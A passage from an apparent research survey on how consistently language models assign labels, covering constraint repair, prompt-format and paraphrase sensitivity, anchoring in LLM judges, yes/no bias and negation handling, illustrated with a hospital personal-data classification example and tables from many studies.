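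Instead of the model's answers, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, repaired its training data. They used people's judgments about which of two summaries is better and reversed 10% of them at random to imitate careless labelling. Such judgments can go round in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. Their method, REPAIR, ranks the summaries by wins and losses and then derives a new, consistent set of comparisons from the ranking. They trained Llama-3-8B on several versions of the data, with these results in per cent:

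| Training data | Agrees with people | No circles among five summaries | Same choice in either order | Reverses its choice for the negated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| Repaired comparisons | 70.1 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| Repaired and negated comparisons | 69.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 |

Training on comparisons, even noisy ones, produced most of the improvement in the first three columns. Repairing the data added about three points of consistency but didn't increase agreement with people. Consistency under negation improved only when the training data included negated questions. In *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a survey of such methods, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) likewise warn that improving one type of consistency need not improve the others. A hospital that trained a model to handle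 entailments couldn't assume that the model also handled "not anonymous" correctly.

In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained three small models to be less sensitive to paraphrase. Each had to restate a multiple-choice question, paraphrase it, and check that the answer stayed the same. On general-knowledge questions, training reduced the typical standard deviation of Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy across wordings from about 22 percentage points to 16. The reductions for Mistral-7B (16 to 14) and Qwen3-4B (14 to 13) were much smaller.

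Llama's larger gain may partly reflect how Choi chose the questions. The benchmark contains only questions on which the untrained Llama model had been inconsistent, so almost any change to that model would tend to make it look more consistent. On mathematical questions, Llama became more consistent but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.4% to 40.5% while its consistency got slightly worse, and only Qwen improved on both.

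### Right labels, wrong repairs

Repair can also change a correct label to fit incorrect ones. Macaw had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat. BeliefBank's solver reversed that answer because Macaw had also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak constraints connected these properties to cats, and together they outweighed a strong constraint that a rat is not a feline.

A norm base can prevent that mistake by making its definitions unbreakable, but repair can still replace a correct label with a wrong one. Suppose the hospital's message does identify a patient. The model's original label for $I$ is then correct, and its other two labels are wrong. With the probability of "anonymous" at 0.75, the minimal repair changes $I$, which makes all three labels wrong. Because the labels are now consistent, a later check of the constraints would not detect the errors.

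This could happen quite often, because the labels aren't independent. A model that overlooks a patient's name will probably answer both that the message contains no personal data and that it is anonymous. The solver adds the two costs as if they were separate evidence against $I$, although both come from the same oversight. Asking each question in several wordings and taking the majority answer has a similar weakness if the model overlooks the name every time.

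The hospital should therefore keep the original labels next to the repaired ones, and have people read a sample of the repaired messages to check whether repair fixes more labels than it makes wrong. People's corrections can also help with other cases. After the first tenth of the questions, Kassner and colleagues had a person correct the wrong answers, about six on average. F1 and consistency each ended up two points higher, not counting the corrected answers.

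Someone also has to write the constraints. Kassner and colleagues selected theirs from existing databases of general knowledge and filtered many by hand, even for a subject as simple as animals and plants. This work is easier for norm bases, because laws and policies often define their own terms and experts can check the constraints along with the rules.

But a wrong constraint does more damage than a wrong label, because it affects every case it covers. Suppose a message names a nurse and no patient. A reader who takes "anonymous" to mean nobody could identify the patient would correctly label the message as both anonymous and containing personal data. The hospital's second constraint forbids that combination, so the solver has to change a correct label in every such message. The constraint is sound only if "anonymous" means the message identifies nobody, and the question to the model has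 to make that clear.

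## Whether labels change with wording or the tests make it seem so

Proponents of all four views assume that a model's labels change with the wording of the question. Some researchers think a changed label shows that the model has no settled judgment about the case. Others think much of the change comes from the testing, because the model answers partly at random, the scoring program misreads its replies, or the answer format makes a particular word more likely.

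The dispute goes back to studies of prompt formats from 2023 and 2024. According to *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Sclar and colleagues found that trivial formatting changes could move accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In *POSIX*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) called for a dedicated way to measure such sensitivity.

Suppose the hospital rewords its question about personal data and 100 of 1,000 labels change. To find out how many of those changes reflect the model's judgment, the designer has to subtract those with other causes.

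### Changes that repetition alone produces

The easiest cause to remove is chance. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, do this by sending each original prompt twice. They call the share of verdicts that stay the same on repetition the consistency rate, $CR$, so the repeat baseline is $1-CR$. The share that stay the same when the researchers alter the prompt is the robustness rate, $RR$. The excess is the difference between the two rates of change:

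$$E = (1-RR)-(1-CR) = CR-RR$$

If 40 of the hospital's labels change when the program repeats the original question, the excess is 6 percentage points, not 10. To check whether an excess could be due to chance, Lukassen and colleagues shuffle the answers to each item, so that any of them can be treated as the answer to the repeated question, and count how often the shuffled data give an excess as large as the real one.

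The excess can understate the effect of wording, because a chance reversal sometimes undoes a reversal that the new wording caused. If rewording reverses a share $w$ of yes/no labels and chance independently reverses a share $n$, the observed change is $w+n-2wn$, and the excess is

$$E = w(1-2n)$$

With $w=0.10$ and $n=0.09$, the excess is 8.2%, so the error is small. But a model that chooses between two labels with equal probability has $n=0.5$ and an excess of zero, however the designer words the question. A low excess is therefore reassuring only if the repeat baseline is also low.

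### Answers that the scoring misreads

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that bad scoring caused many of the reported effects. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates for each benchmark. The templates varied the instructions and the answer format, such as "A:" or "(1)" for the first option, but not the questions.

Many earlier studies had scored replies by a fixed rule, such as comparing the probabilities of the listed options or searching the reply for a pattern. Under these rules, a correct answer in an unexpected form counts as wrong. When Google's Gemma 2 was scored this way on a set of science questions, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% as the instruction changed, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Guessing among four options would also produce 25%, and a new instruction is unlikely to have removed all of the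 model's ability to answer. When a second language model judged whether each reply matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

Rankings of the four open models also became more stable when the second model replaced the fixed rule, with the average correlation between rankings under different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the fixed rule could recognize equivalent expressions, it gave almost the same stability as the second model. So the instability came from rules too rigid to recognize equivalent answers, rather than from scoring by rule in general.

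This is strong evidence about averages, but Hua and colleagues also collected data on individual questions. For each benchmark, they had people check one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. The model was right under every template or wrong under every template on only 73% of the questions. The figure was 88% for short factual questions and 52% for the hardest science questions. Because people checked these answers, a rigid scoring rule can't explain the other 27%.

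A question counts toward that 27% if even one of its twelve answers is odd, so the figure makes the answers look less consistent than they typically were. Hua and colleagues take the data to show that templates hardly matter. They are probably right when the aim is to compare models, because the questions that a template makes a model get wrong are offset by those it makes the model get right. But a norm base applies its rules to one case at a time, and in a hospital, wrongly withholding one message does not make up for wrongly sharing another.

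### The word "yes" and its place on the page

The argument that label changes are a test artefact can apply even when answers are scored correctly. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, accepts that the answers change but attributes much of the change to the answer format.

A model that answers "yes" to a yes/no question gives a verdict, but it also picks a particular word and, usually, the option printed first. To separate these three, Huang asked about the same decision in opposite terms, reversed the printed order, and replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B. The experiment covered 20 moral dilemmas and ten models in 23 configurations, with about 1.35 million trials.

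Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest apparent bias. With "yes" printed first, it scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 means answering "no" whatever the question asks. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 and its printed position for −0.21. With "no" printed first, the position effect changes sign, so the score would be −0.49. Under the neutral labels, the model showed no clear preference for rejecting things (+0.04). Someone testing with only one format would have mistaken its bias towards the word "no" and the second option for a moral attitude.

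The models also had a fairly stable underlying judgment. Huang had them rate each course of action on numerical scales, in 24 forms, and the ratings varied little between forms. The models also stated their decisions in free text, which two other models transcribed. The transcribers agreed on 99.3% of the responses, and whenever both found a decision, they found the same one. The transcribed decisions matched the ratings well, with a median correlation of 0.87. If two quite different methods recover nearly the same judgment, it seems wrong to conclude from unstable yes/no answers that the model has no judgment.

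Huang describes the relation between judgment and answer with a short formula:

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

In the hospital example, $\theta$ is how far the model leans towards "contains personal data", from −1 to 1. The format shifts the answer up by $m$ in one form of the question and down by $m$ in the other. The parameter $s$ sets how gradually the answer moves from one side to the other, so with a small $s$ the model switches abruptly when the lean passes zero. The result $p$ is the probability that the label is "yes".

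Take $m=0.2$ and $s=0.2$, values chosen only for illustration. One message mentions a room number and is a close case, with $\theta=0.05$. Another gives a patient's full name, with $\theta=0.8$. If the system draws its answers at random with these probabilities:

| | Room number | Full name |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in the favourable form | 78% | 99.3% |
| "Yes" in the unfavourable form | 32% | 95.3% |
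| Labels differ when the program repeats the favourable form | 35% | 1.3% |
| Labels differ between the two forms | 60% | 5.3% |
| Excess | 25 points | 4 points |

The push is the same for both messages, but it matters much more for the close case. If the system takes the likelier answer instead of sampling one, the form can change the label only when $\theta$ lies between $-m$ and $m$. This is true of the message with the room number but not the one with the full name.

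So the number of unstable labels depends on the cases as well as the model. A test built from disputed cases, such as the insurance scenarios, will make a model look less stable than it would be on a hospital's routine messages, and a test built from easy cases will make it look more stable. Gemini 3 Flash showed little bias overall, but only three of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close for it. According to the formula, it was steady because the other cases were easy, not because the push was small. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was robust, since it barely moved even though 17 of the dilemmas were close for it.

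Huang's own results limit how much the format can explain. In the ordinary comparison of opposite questions, GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased, at −0.08. But with neutral labels, and with order and labels balanced, it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. Neither the word "yes" nor its position can cause that, because the effect also appeared with other sets of labels. Several of the newest models had the same problem to a smaller degree. Reasoning greatly reduced some effects, including Sonnet 4.5's, but left others almost unchanged.

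### Judges of 2026 and typed decision models

Lukassen and colleagues also found that close calls matter when models act as judges. The judge reads a question and two answers and decides which answer is better. Twelve tests alter the prompt in ways that mostly shouldn't matter. Some swap the two answers, pad one of them, rewrite it in an angry or cheerful tone, or add an invented citation. Others name a famous model as the source of an answer or claim that 90% of people prefer it. None of the tests rewords the question the judge has to decide, so they show how a model reacts to irrelevant features of a message, not to a new wording of a predicate.

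The middle column gives the excess averaged across the tests, and the last column gives the repeat baseline on ordinary user questions. Both are per 100 verdicts.

| Judge | Excess | Changes on plain repetition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 11.3 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9.3 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.6 | 8.9 |
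| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9.7 | 9.3 |
| Eight typed decision models | 7.8 to 13.4 | 0 to 9.5 |

Sensitivity to the order of the answers, once the best-known weakness of such judges, has almost disappeared. Swapping the answers affected at most 6 of 100 prompts beyond chance in the five judges of 2026, compared with 21 and 37 in the two older ones. But the median 2026 judge still reacted wrongly to 9.7 of 100 prompts beyond chance, slightly more than GPT-4o. The newer judges mark down padded answers even when they are better, and they respond to emotional tone and citations as strongly as the older ones did.

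Some of those 9.7 reactions may be reasonable. In the items that test tone, both answers are correct and the better one is just clearer. An emotional rewrite can make it less clear, and a judge is then right to prefer the other. Some rewrites reversed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, as one would expect if a few of them had made the answer worse. Lukassen and colleagues say that only human judgments of the same items could settle this. Marking an answer down for an invented citation may also be reasonable, because many of those citations were implausible.

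Typed decision models are a newer alternative to judges that write text. They take a question with a fixed set of options and return a probability for each option in a single pass. Most are language models retrained for this purpose. In principle, they suit a norm base well, because it needs answers to questions with fixed options, such as "does this message contain personal data, yes or no?" In these tests, a typical 2026 language-model judge cost 37 times as much as a typed decision model and took six times as long.

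Six of the eight typed models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on user questions. Because of this steadiness, counting only changed verdicts makes them look better than they are. By that count, the median typed model beat the median 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests, but by excess it won only three. The order of the answers affected the verdicts of all eight typed models, although the prompt included an instruction to ignore it. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical typed model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

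Changing the layout of the request changed some verdicts even when the text stayed the same. Putting the question and each answer in separate fields, or asking one question per criterion and averaging, changed about 5% of the typed models' verdicts. Clef Flash, a model from Cloudflare, gave the same verdict every time the researchers repeated a prompt, but a new layout changed more than 9% of its verdicts.

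As Huang's formula would predict, most cues mainly affected close calls. A typed model reversed 30% of the verdicts it gave with a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. But tone, and citations attached to the better answer, also reversed confident verdicts. Several cues often moved a probability by more than ten points without reversing the verdict. A shift of three points was enough to switch the hospital's cheapest repair, so a system that uses the probabilities could change its verdict even when the label stays the same.

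Typed models and the 2026 language models tended to go wrong on the same prompts. When Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked models the same legal questions repeatedly, the questions that drew unstable answers mostly differed from model to model. The tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, but the contrast fits the idea that chance changes depend on the model, while the effect of a cue depends largely on the case.

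### An earlier label in the prompt

An earlier label for the same case is a cue that a norm base could easily supply by itself. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 short texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score. The researchers had drawn that score at random from below 4, the mark for acceptance, but nothing in the prompt indicated that it was random.

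Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the note was included. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. The researchers also examined GPT-4.1's scoring of one text in detail. The model assigned a 93% probability to a score of 5 without the note. Adding the note moved almost all the probability to 4, with little difference between an earlier score of 1.0 and one of 3.9.

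The next task closely resembles a predicate in a norm base. A messaging company had to classify messages as compliant, drifting from the approved campaign, or prohibited, and people had labelled 441 of them. GPT-4.1 classified 219 of these once without an earlier label and once with a wrong one in the prompt. The wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%. Of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without an earlier label, it switched to the wrong label on 17 (10.2%). An older classifier had got the other 222 messages wrong, and showing GPT-4.1 the old label cut the share it corrected from 21.6% to 11.3%.

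Chance is a poor explanation for a net loss of accuracy, because repeating a question corrects, on average, as many answers as it makes wrong. A warning to ignore the earlier label removed the average loss in this task but didn't help with the numerical scores. Step-by-step reasoning didn't clearly help with either.

It is less clear that the model was wrong to use the label. A sensible person would give some weight to a colleague's finding that a message contains personal data. But a hospital runs a second check to get an independent opinion, and if its program includes the stored label in the prompt, the second answer partly repeats the first.

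Other additions to a prompt change the question itself. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used a language model to label 18,797 work tasks in each of 124 countries by whether current technology could feasibly take over part of the work. In low-income countries, 43% of the labels changed from "exposed" to "not exposed" when the model considered local conditions instead of American ones. These labels should depend on the country, because a task that is feasible to automate in one place may not be in another. Garg and colleagues also warn that labels that agree across prompts can share the same error, so they compared the labels with firms' actual use of technology.

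### Rewording the question itself

Fewer studies change only the wording of the question. Faghih and colleagues had a model paraphrase questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They discarded paraphrases that were too close to the original wording and used two separate checks to remove any that changed the meaning. Thirteen models then answered in their own words, with settings meant to rule out random choice.

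Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, and never by more than 7.3, but results on individual questions were less stable. Each result could be correct, incorrect or no attempt. For GPT-4.1 on short factual questions, the most common result across all the wordings was correct 38.4% of the time, compared with 38.3% for the original wording. Yet the most common result differed from the original wording's result for 13.9% of the questions, and at least two wordings gave different results for 29.7%. On school mathematics, those figures were 3.1% and 15.1%. In the least stable combination of model and benchmark, more than 47% of the questions had conflicting results.

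Some of these conflicts may still be artefacts of the test. People who checked a sample of the paraphrases agreed in 92% to 98% of cases, so a few paraphrases may well have asked a different question. If 4% of paraphrases changed the meaning and each question had five paraphrases, about 18% of the questions would have at least one bad paraphrase ($1-0.96^5$). That could produce a good part of the conflicts, though it would rarely change the most common result. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks led to the same conclusions.

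The repeated legal questions showed that deterministic settings don't fully remove chance either, at least for models that a company hosts. Without a baseline from repeating identical prompts, some of the changes that Faghih and colleagues attribute to wording may be due to chance.

A model can also produce consistent results by declining to answer. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was one of the most consistent models on the factual questions, mostly for this reason. On a subset of those questions, it attempted only about one in twenty.

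Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, paraphrased about 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times each and gave them to 34 older models. They kept the answer format and the order of the options fixed, so neither can explain the results. The models' scores fell, but their ranking stayed fairly stable. The fall again points to something other than chance, though the original wording may have been in the models' training data, which would have raised their scores on it.

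Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, come closest to rewording a predicate. They asked nine open models to sort real legal, financial and medical cases into categories. In the multiple-choice version, the model chose from four options, but the question named one of them, sometimes the right one and sometimes a wrong one. The question was worded as "Is this a courts question?", "This is a courts question, correct?" or "This is a courts question, right?" The table gives the percentage of correct choices for four of the models.

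| Model | Right category named | Right category named, correct in all three phrasings | Wrong category named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.9 | 79.4 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6 | 77.8 | 47.7 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.3 | 67.2 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 64.0 | 61.0 |

The difference between the first two columns of figures shows the effect of phrasing alone, which is a modest three to nine points across all nine models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference of 3.3 points means that it got between 5% and 10% of the cases right in some phrasings and wrong in others. Naming a wrong category had a far larger effect, lowering Mistral 7B's score by 60 points, though Llama 3.1 70B's by only six. In a multiple-choice question, the named category acts as a cue, so most of the smaller models' apparent sensitivity to wording is a tendency to accept a suggestion. Other versions of the questions added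 a premise that pointed to one of the categories, which is also a cue.

Kim and colleagues also report that in the yes/no version no model answered every variant of even a single case correctly. Low accuracy alone could explain this. Each case had about 63 variants, many of them negated, and a model that was right 57% of the time, with independent errors, would almost never get all 63 right. Average accuracy was between 52% and 61%, and always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. These models had to answer in at most eight tokens, or word fragments, and could hardly do the task in that format, so they are a poor guide to how a capable model would respond to rewording.

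None of these experiments directly answers the hospital's question. Lukassen and colleagues measured how current judges' labels varied when a question was repeated, but did not reword it. The studies that reworded questions used older or smaller models with deterministic settings. To answer the hospital's question, someone would have to give a current model several wordings of the hospital's own predicates and repeat each wording many times.

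### A classifier that always asks in the same format

Even if a future study showed that every effect of wording came from the answer format, the hospital would still have a problem, because its program uses a format too. The program prints "yes or no" in a fixed order, reads the first word of the reply and passes it to the rule engine, so any effect of the format on the answer carries through to the verdict.

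A fixed format also makes the effect harder to notice, because the labels may repeat perfectly while the format pushes every close case in the same direction. In Huang's formula with $m=0.2$ and a format that favours "yes", every message whose $\theta$ lies between −0.2 and 0 gets the label "contains personal data", although the model leans slightly the other way. If 50 of 1,000 messages fall in that range, the hospital withholds all 50. With a format that favours "no", it would instead share the messages between 0 and 0.2, which the model leans towards calling personal data. Random errors would fall in both directions, but here the choice of format determines the direction. Under a prohibition on sharing, wrongly withholding a message has very different consequences from wrongly sharing one.

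Rigid scoring can cause the same problem outside the laboratory. A program that stores "no" unless the reply begins with "yes" would record "no" for the reply "The message names a patient". The model's judgment is correct, but because of this scoring artefact the program doesn't apply the prohibition, and the message naming the patient may be sent.

The artefact argument affects the remedy. If the model's judgment is unstable, the hospital needs another source of facts, but if the format is at fault, it can keep the model and change how it asks. Based on Huang's experiment, the hospital could let the model state its decision in free text and have a second model transcribe it, which adds a second call for every label. In 2.5% of the responses to the moral dilemmas, at least one of the two transcribers found no clear decision. When that happens, the hospital could send the message to a member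 of staff instead of forcing a "yes" or a "no".

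## Whether models give incompatible labels to related predicates

A model can answer each question the same way every time and still give labels that cannot all be true. The simplest check is to ask whether a case has a property and, in a separate request, whether it lacks that property. Exactly one answer should be "yes".

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) put such pairs of questions to 14 models in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*. The models judged whether 1,000 answers to factual questions were truthful, whether 300 chatbot responses gave concrete help with something prohibited (a successful "jailbreak"), whether 1,000 comments were toxic, and whether 1,000 sentences were grammatical. For the opposed questions, they judged whether the item was "not truthful", "non-toxic" or "incorrect", or whether the response "avoided" giving such help. Each model had to think step by step and write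 a one-sentence reason before answering "yes" or "no".

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a model gave the same answer to both questions. The last column gives the acquiescence bias, which is the overall share of "yes" answers minus the correct 50%, in percentage points.

| Model | Truth | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 | −0.8 |
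| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 | −1.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.6 | 11.7 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.6 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.6 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 8.0 | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 41.1 | 7.4 | 22.6 | 23.7 | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.3 | +0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.0 | +2.2 |
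| Qwen 2.5 32B | 10.5 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 8.2 | +1.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.3 | 32.7 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 16.7 | −2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 59.5 | −18.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.0 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 20.2 | 47.7 | +0.2 |

Every model gave some incompatible labels on every task. GPT-5-mini had the lowest average contradiction rate, at 5.69%. Two of the smallest models contradicted themselves on more than half the pairs, which is worse than tossing a fair coin for each answer. These rates are still far below most of the glut rates from long verify-and-refute prompts, which told the model to argue for each side.

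Random variation between runs explains little of GPT-5-mini's rate of incompatible labels. When Hwang and colleagues ran identical prompts three times, the model's answers disagreed in only 0.8% of cases, about 4.9 percentage points below that rate. They did not measure this baseline for any other model.

Some of the contradictions also appear in the stated reasons. GPT-5 judged a response that outlined a video game glorifying violence against civilians. Asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, it answered "yes" because the response listed specific design elements. It also answered "yes" when asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, because the description was too general. The two reasons describe the same text in opposite ways, so a loose reading of "avoid" can't explain the contradiction.

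### What a habit of answering "yes" does to a set of constraints

A model that handles negation correctly can still contradict itself. It may answer "yes" whenever it can't tell, as with the 200 messages in the earlier example, and so affirm two opposed statements. A model that tends to answer "no" in such cases would deny both.

The two published figures for each model show how much of each there was. If a share $y$ of the pairs gets "yes" twice and a share $n$ gets "no" twice, then

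$$\text{inconsistency} = y+n, \qquad \text{acquiescence bias} = \frac{y-n}{2}$$

The table below shows the solutions to these equations for five models. Each task counts in proportion to its number of items, as in the bias figure, so the totals differ slightly from the averages above.

| Model | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% | 1.8% |
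| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 11.2% | 47.6% |

All four OpenAI models lean towards "no" and all four Llama models towards "yes", while the Qwen models are split. The biases in the first table look small, but nearly four in five of GPT-5's contradictions are double denials. Huang's experiment on answer formats suggests that some of this leaning comes from the word "no" or its place in the prompt, two effects that a single answer format can't separate.

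The direction matters because constraints don't catch both habits equally well:

| Habit | Contradictories | Contraries | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to everything | violated | violated | satisfied |
| "No" to everything | violated | satisfied | satisfied |

The hospital has one entailment (any message that identifies a patient contains personal data) and one pair of contraries (no message both contains personal data and is anonymous). A model that tends to answer "yes" will sometimes violate the second constraint, but one that tends to answer "no", as GPT-5 does, can miss a patient's name without violating either. To detect this tendency, the hospital would need a pair of contradictories, such as "contains personal data" and "is free of personal data", because a model can't consistently answer "no" to both.

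Llama 3.2 1B had almost no bias but contradicted itself on two thirds of the pairs, so a bias near zero doesn't show that a model is consistent. Bias can also be near zero because double affirmations and double denials cancel out. This cancellation would happen, for example, if a model ignored the negation, because it would answer "yes" twice about every toxic comment and "no" twice about every harmless one.

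That may explain the 70.9% for Qwen 2.5 14B on toxicity. The figure is strange because the smaller 7B model's was 5.7%, and Hwang and colleagues don't account for the difference. Their averages imply that the 14B model answered "yes" to both questions for at least 11% of the comments and "no" to both for at least 34%, so a tendency to give one particular answer can't be the whole cause.

### When "not" is ambiguous or ignored

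The wording of a negation can create apparent contradictions. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models about simple inferences with words like "probably", and varied how they negated the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time when the question began "Is it incorrect that", but only 17.5% of the time when it began "Is it not correct that". For Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 20.8%.

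Those low scores probably reflect ambiguous questions rather than failures of logic. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that he left?" usually invites the listener to confirm that he did leave. A model that reads it this way and answers "yes" has understood the speaker, but the benchmark marks the answer wrong, an ambiguity that Hasan and colleagues acknowledge. The truthfulness task of Hwang and colleagues has a similar problem. It asked "is the ANSWER not truthful", whereas the toxicity and grammar tasks used "non-toxic" and "incorrect". Across the 14 models, inconsistency averaged 25% on truthfulness and 17% to 18% on toxicity and grammar, and the ambiguous "not" may account for some of the difference.

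Newer models still ignore some unambiguous negations. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negation into questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. Hardly anyone would ask such a question on purpose, so treating the negation as a typing error may be reasonable. The questions were also open-ended, so the rates don't apply to yes/no labels.

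The six open models that Yoon and colleagues examined for this repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues trace this to how the models handle negation internally. The models suppress the original answer and promote another of the same kind, but suppression fails when support for the original answer is too strong. Irrelevant cues and answer formats mostly change close calls. If the effect of confidence extends to yes/no questions, however, models could be most likely to overlook "not" in the clearest cases, which is worrying for a norm base.

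### "Should" and "should not" in moral dilemmas

In each pair of opposed questions about toxicity or grammar, exactly one has the answer "yes", so a model that answers both the same way must be wrong about one. A study of moral dilemmas shows that questions about what someone should do need different scoring.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" and, separately, with "He should not rob the store". Two other versions mentioned the goal, for example, saving his daughter even if it means he must rob the store. The models answered each version 30 times.

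Elkins and Chun count a response as endorsing the action if it agrees with "should" or disagrees with "should not". With $P_f$ as the share of such responses under version $f$ of the statement, they define the Negation Sensitivity Index as

$$\text{NSI} = \max_f P_f - \min_f P_f$$

An index of 0 means the version made no difference, and 1 means a complete reversal. Scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 to 0.86 for two small open models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.71. These scores cover all four versions, so they measure more than the effect of "not".

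Reasoning seemed to help. Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without reasoning (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.71) and 0.20 with it (0.06 to 0.40). However, this is only one pair of models, and the intervals overlap.

The index treats "should" and "should not" as contradictories. They are contraries, as Elkins and Chun note themselves, so on the standard reading a model may reject both statements but not accept both. The agreement rates for each group of models are enough to calculate the smallest possible share of incompatible pairs under each way of scoring:

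| Models | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" | Incompatible if contradictories | Incompatible if contraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 24% | 23% | at least 53% | at least 0% |
| US commercial | 25% | 66% | at least 9% | at least 0% |
| Chinese commercial | 37% | 79% | at least 16% | at least 16% |

The small open models look by far the worst if rejecting both statements is an error. If it isn't, the averages are enough to prove contradictions only for the Chinese commercial models, which must have accepted both statements in at least 16% of pairs.

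The choice of scoring also changes the results for individual topics. In the robbery dilemma, the US models agreed 40% of the time that he should rob the store and 2% of the time that he shouldn't, so they rejected both statements at least 58% of the time. Taken literally, rejecting both makes robbery optional, which few people would accept but which isn't a contradiction. Medical dilemmas had the lowest average index, yet the commercial models agreed with "should" 41% of the time and with "should not" 93% of the time in those dilemmas, so at least 34% of the pairs were contradictory under either way of scoring.

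Elkins and Chun argue that the loophole for optional acts hardly matters in practice. Two people coded 198 responses by hand, and only one response described the action as permissible but not required. This is good evidence that the models weren't carefully judging the acts to be optional.

But the same coding also shows that 39 of the 102 responses (38%) that the agree/disagree scoring counted as endorsements did not endorse the act. In 25 of those 39, the model gave reasons against the action, and in most of the others it was undecided or refused to judge. So a model could disagree with "he should not rob the store" and then explain why robbery would be wrong. The sample deliberately included extra negated statements, so 38% isn't the rate for the whole study.

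Some responses give the wrong label but a sound explanation. The required format made this more likely, because the models had to give the decision before the reasons. Among the small open models, 32% of the coded responses had reasons that contradicted the decision, compared with 3% to 5% for the commercial models. A norm base that stores only "agree" or "disagree" would keep the wrong label from these responses and lose the sound explanation.

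A second model used to read the explanations can misclassify them. GPT-4o-mini matched the human coders on 81% of the responses, but it never used the categories for undecided answers and refusals. GPT-5-mini reduced the coders' five categories to two. A hospital that relied on such a model to find unclear cases would therefore miss them.

### Obligation, permission and the word "must"

A norm base can also depend on labels about norms, for example when a program scans the hospital's policies for obligations. Adding a single word can change the label. Park and colleagues asked models whether each of 445 everyday sentences was "deontic", meaning that it concerned what is obligatory or permitted. GPT-4o answered "yes" for 2% of the original sentences, for 98% after the researchers added words such as "must" or "ought to", and for 98% with negated forms such as "must not".

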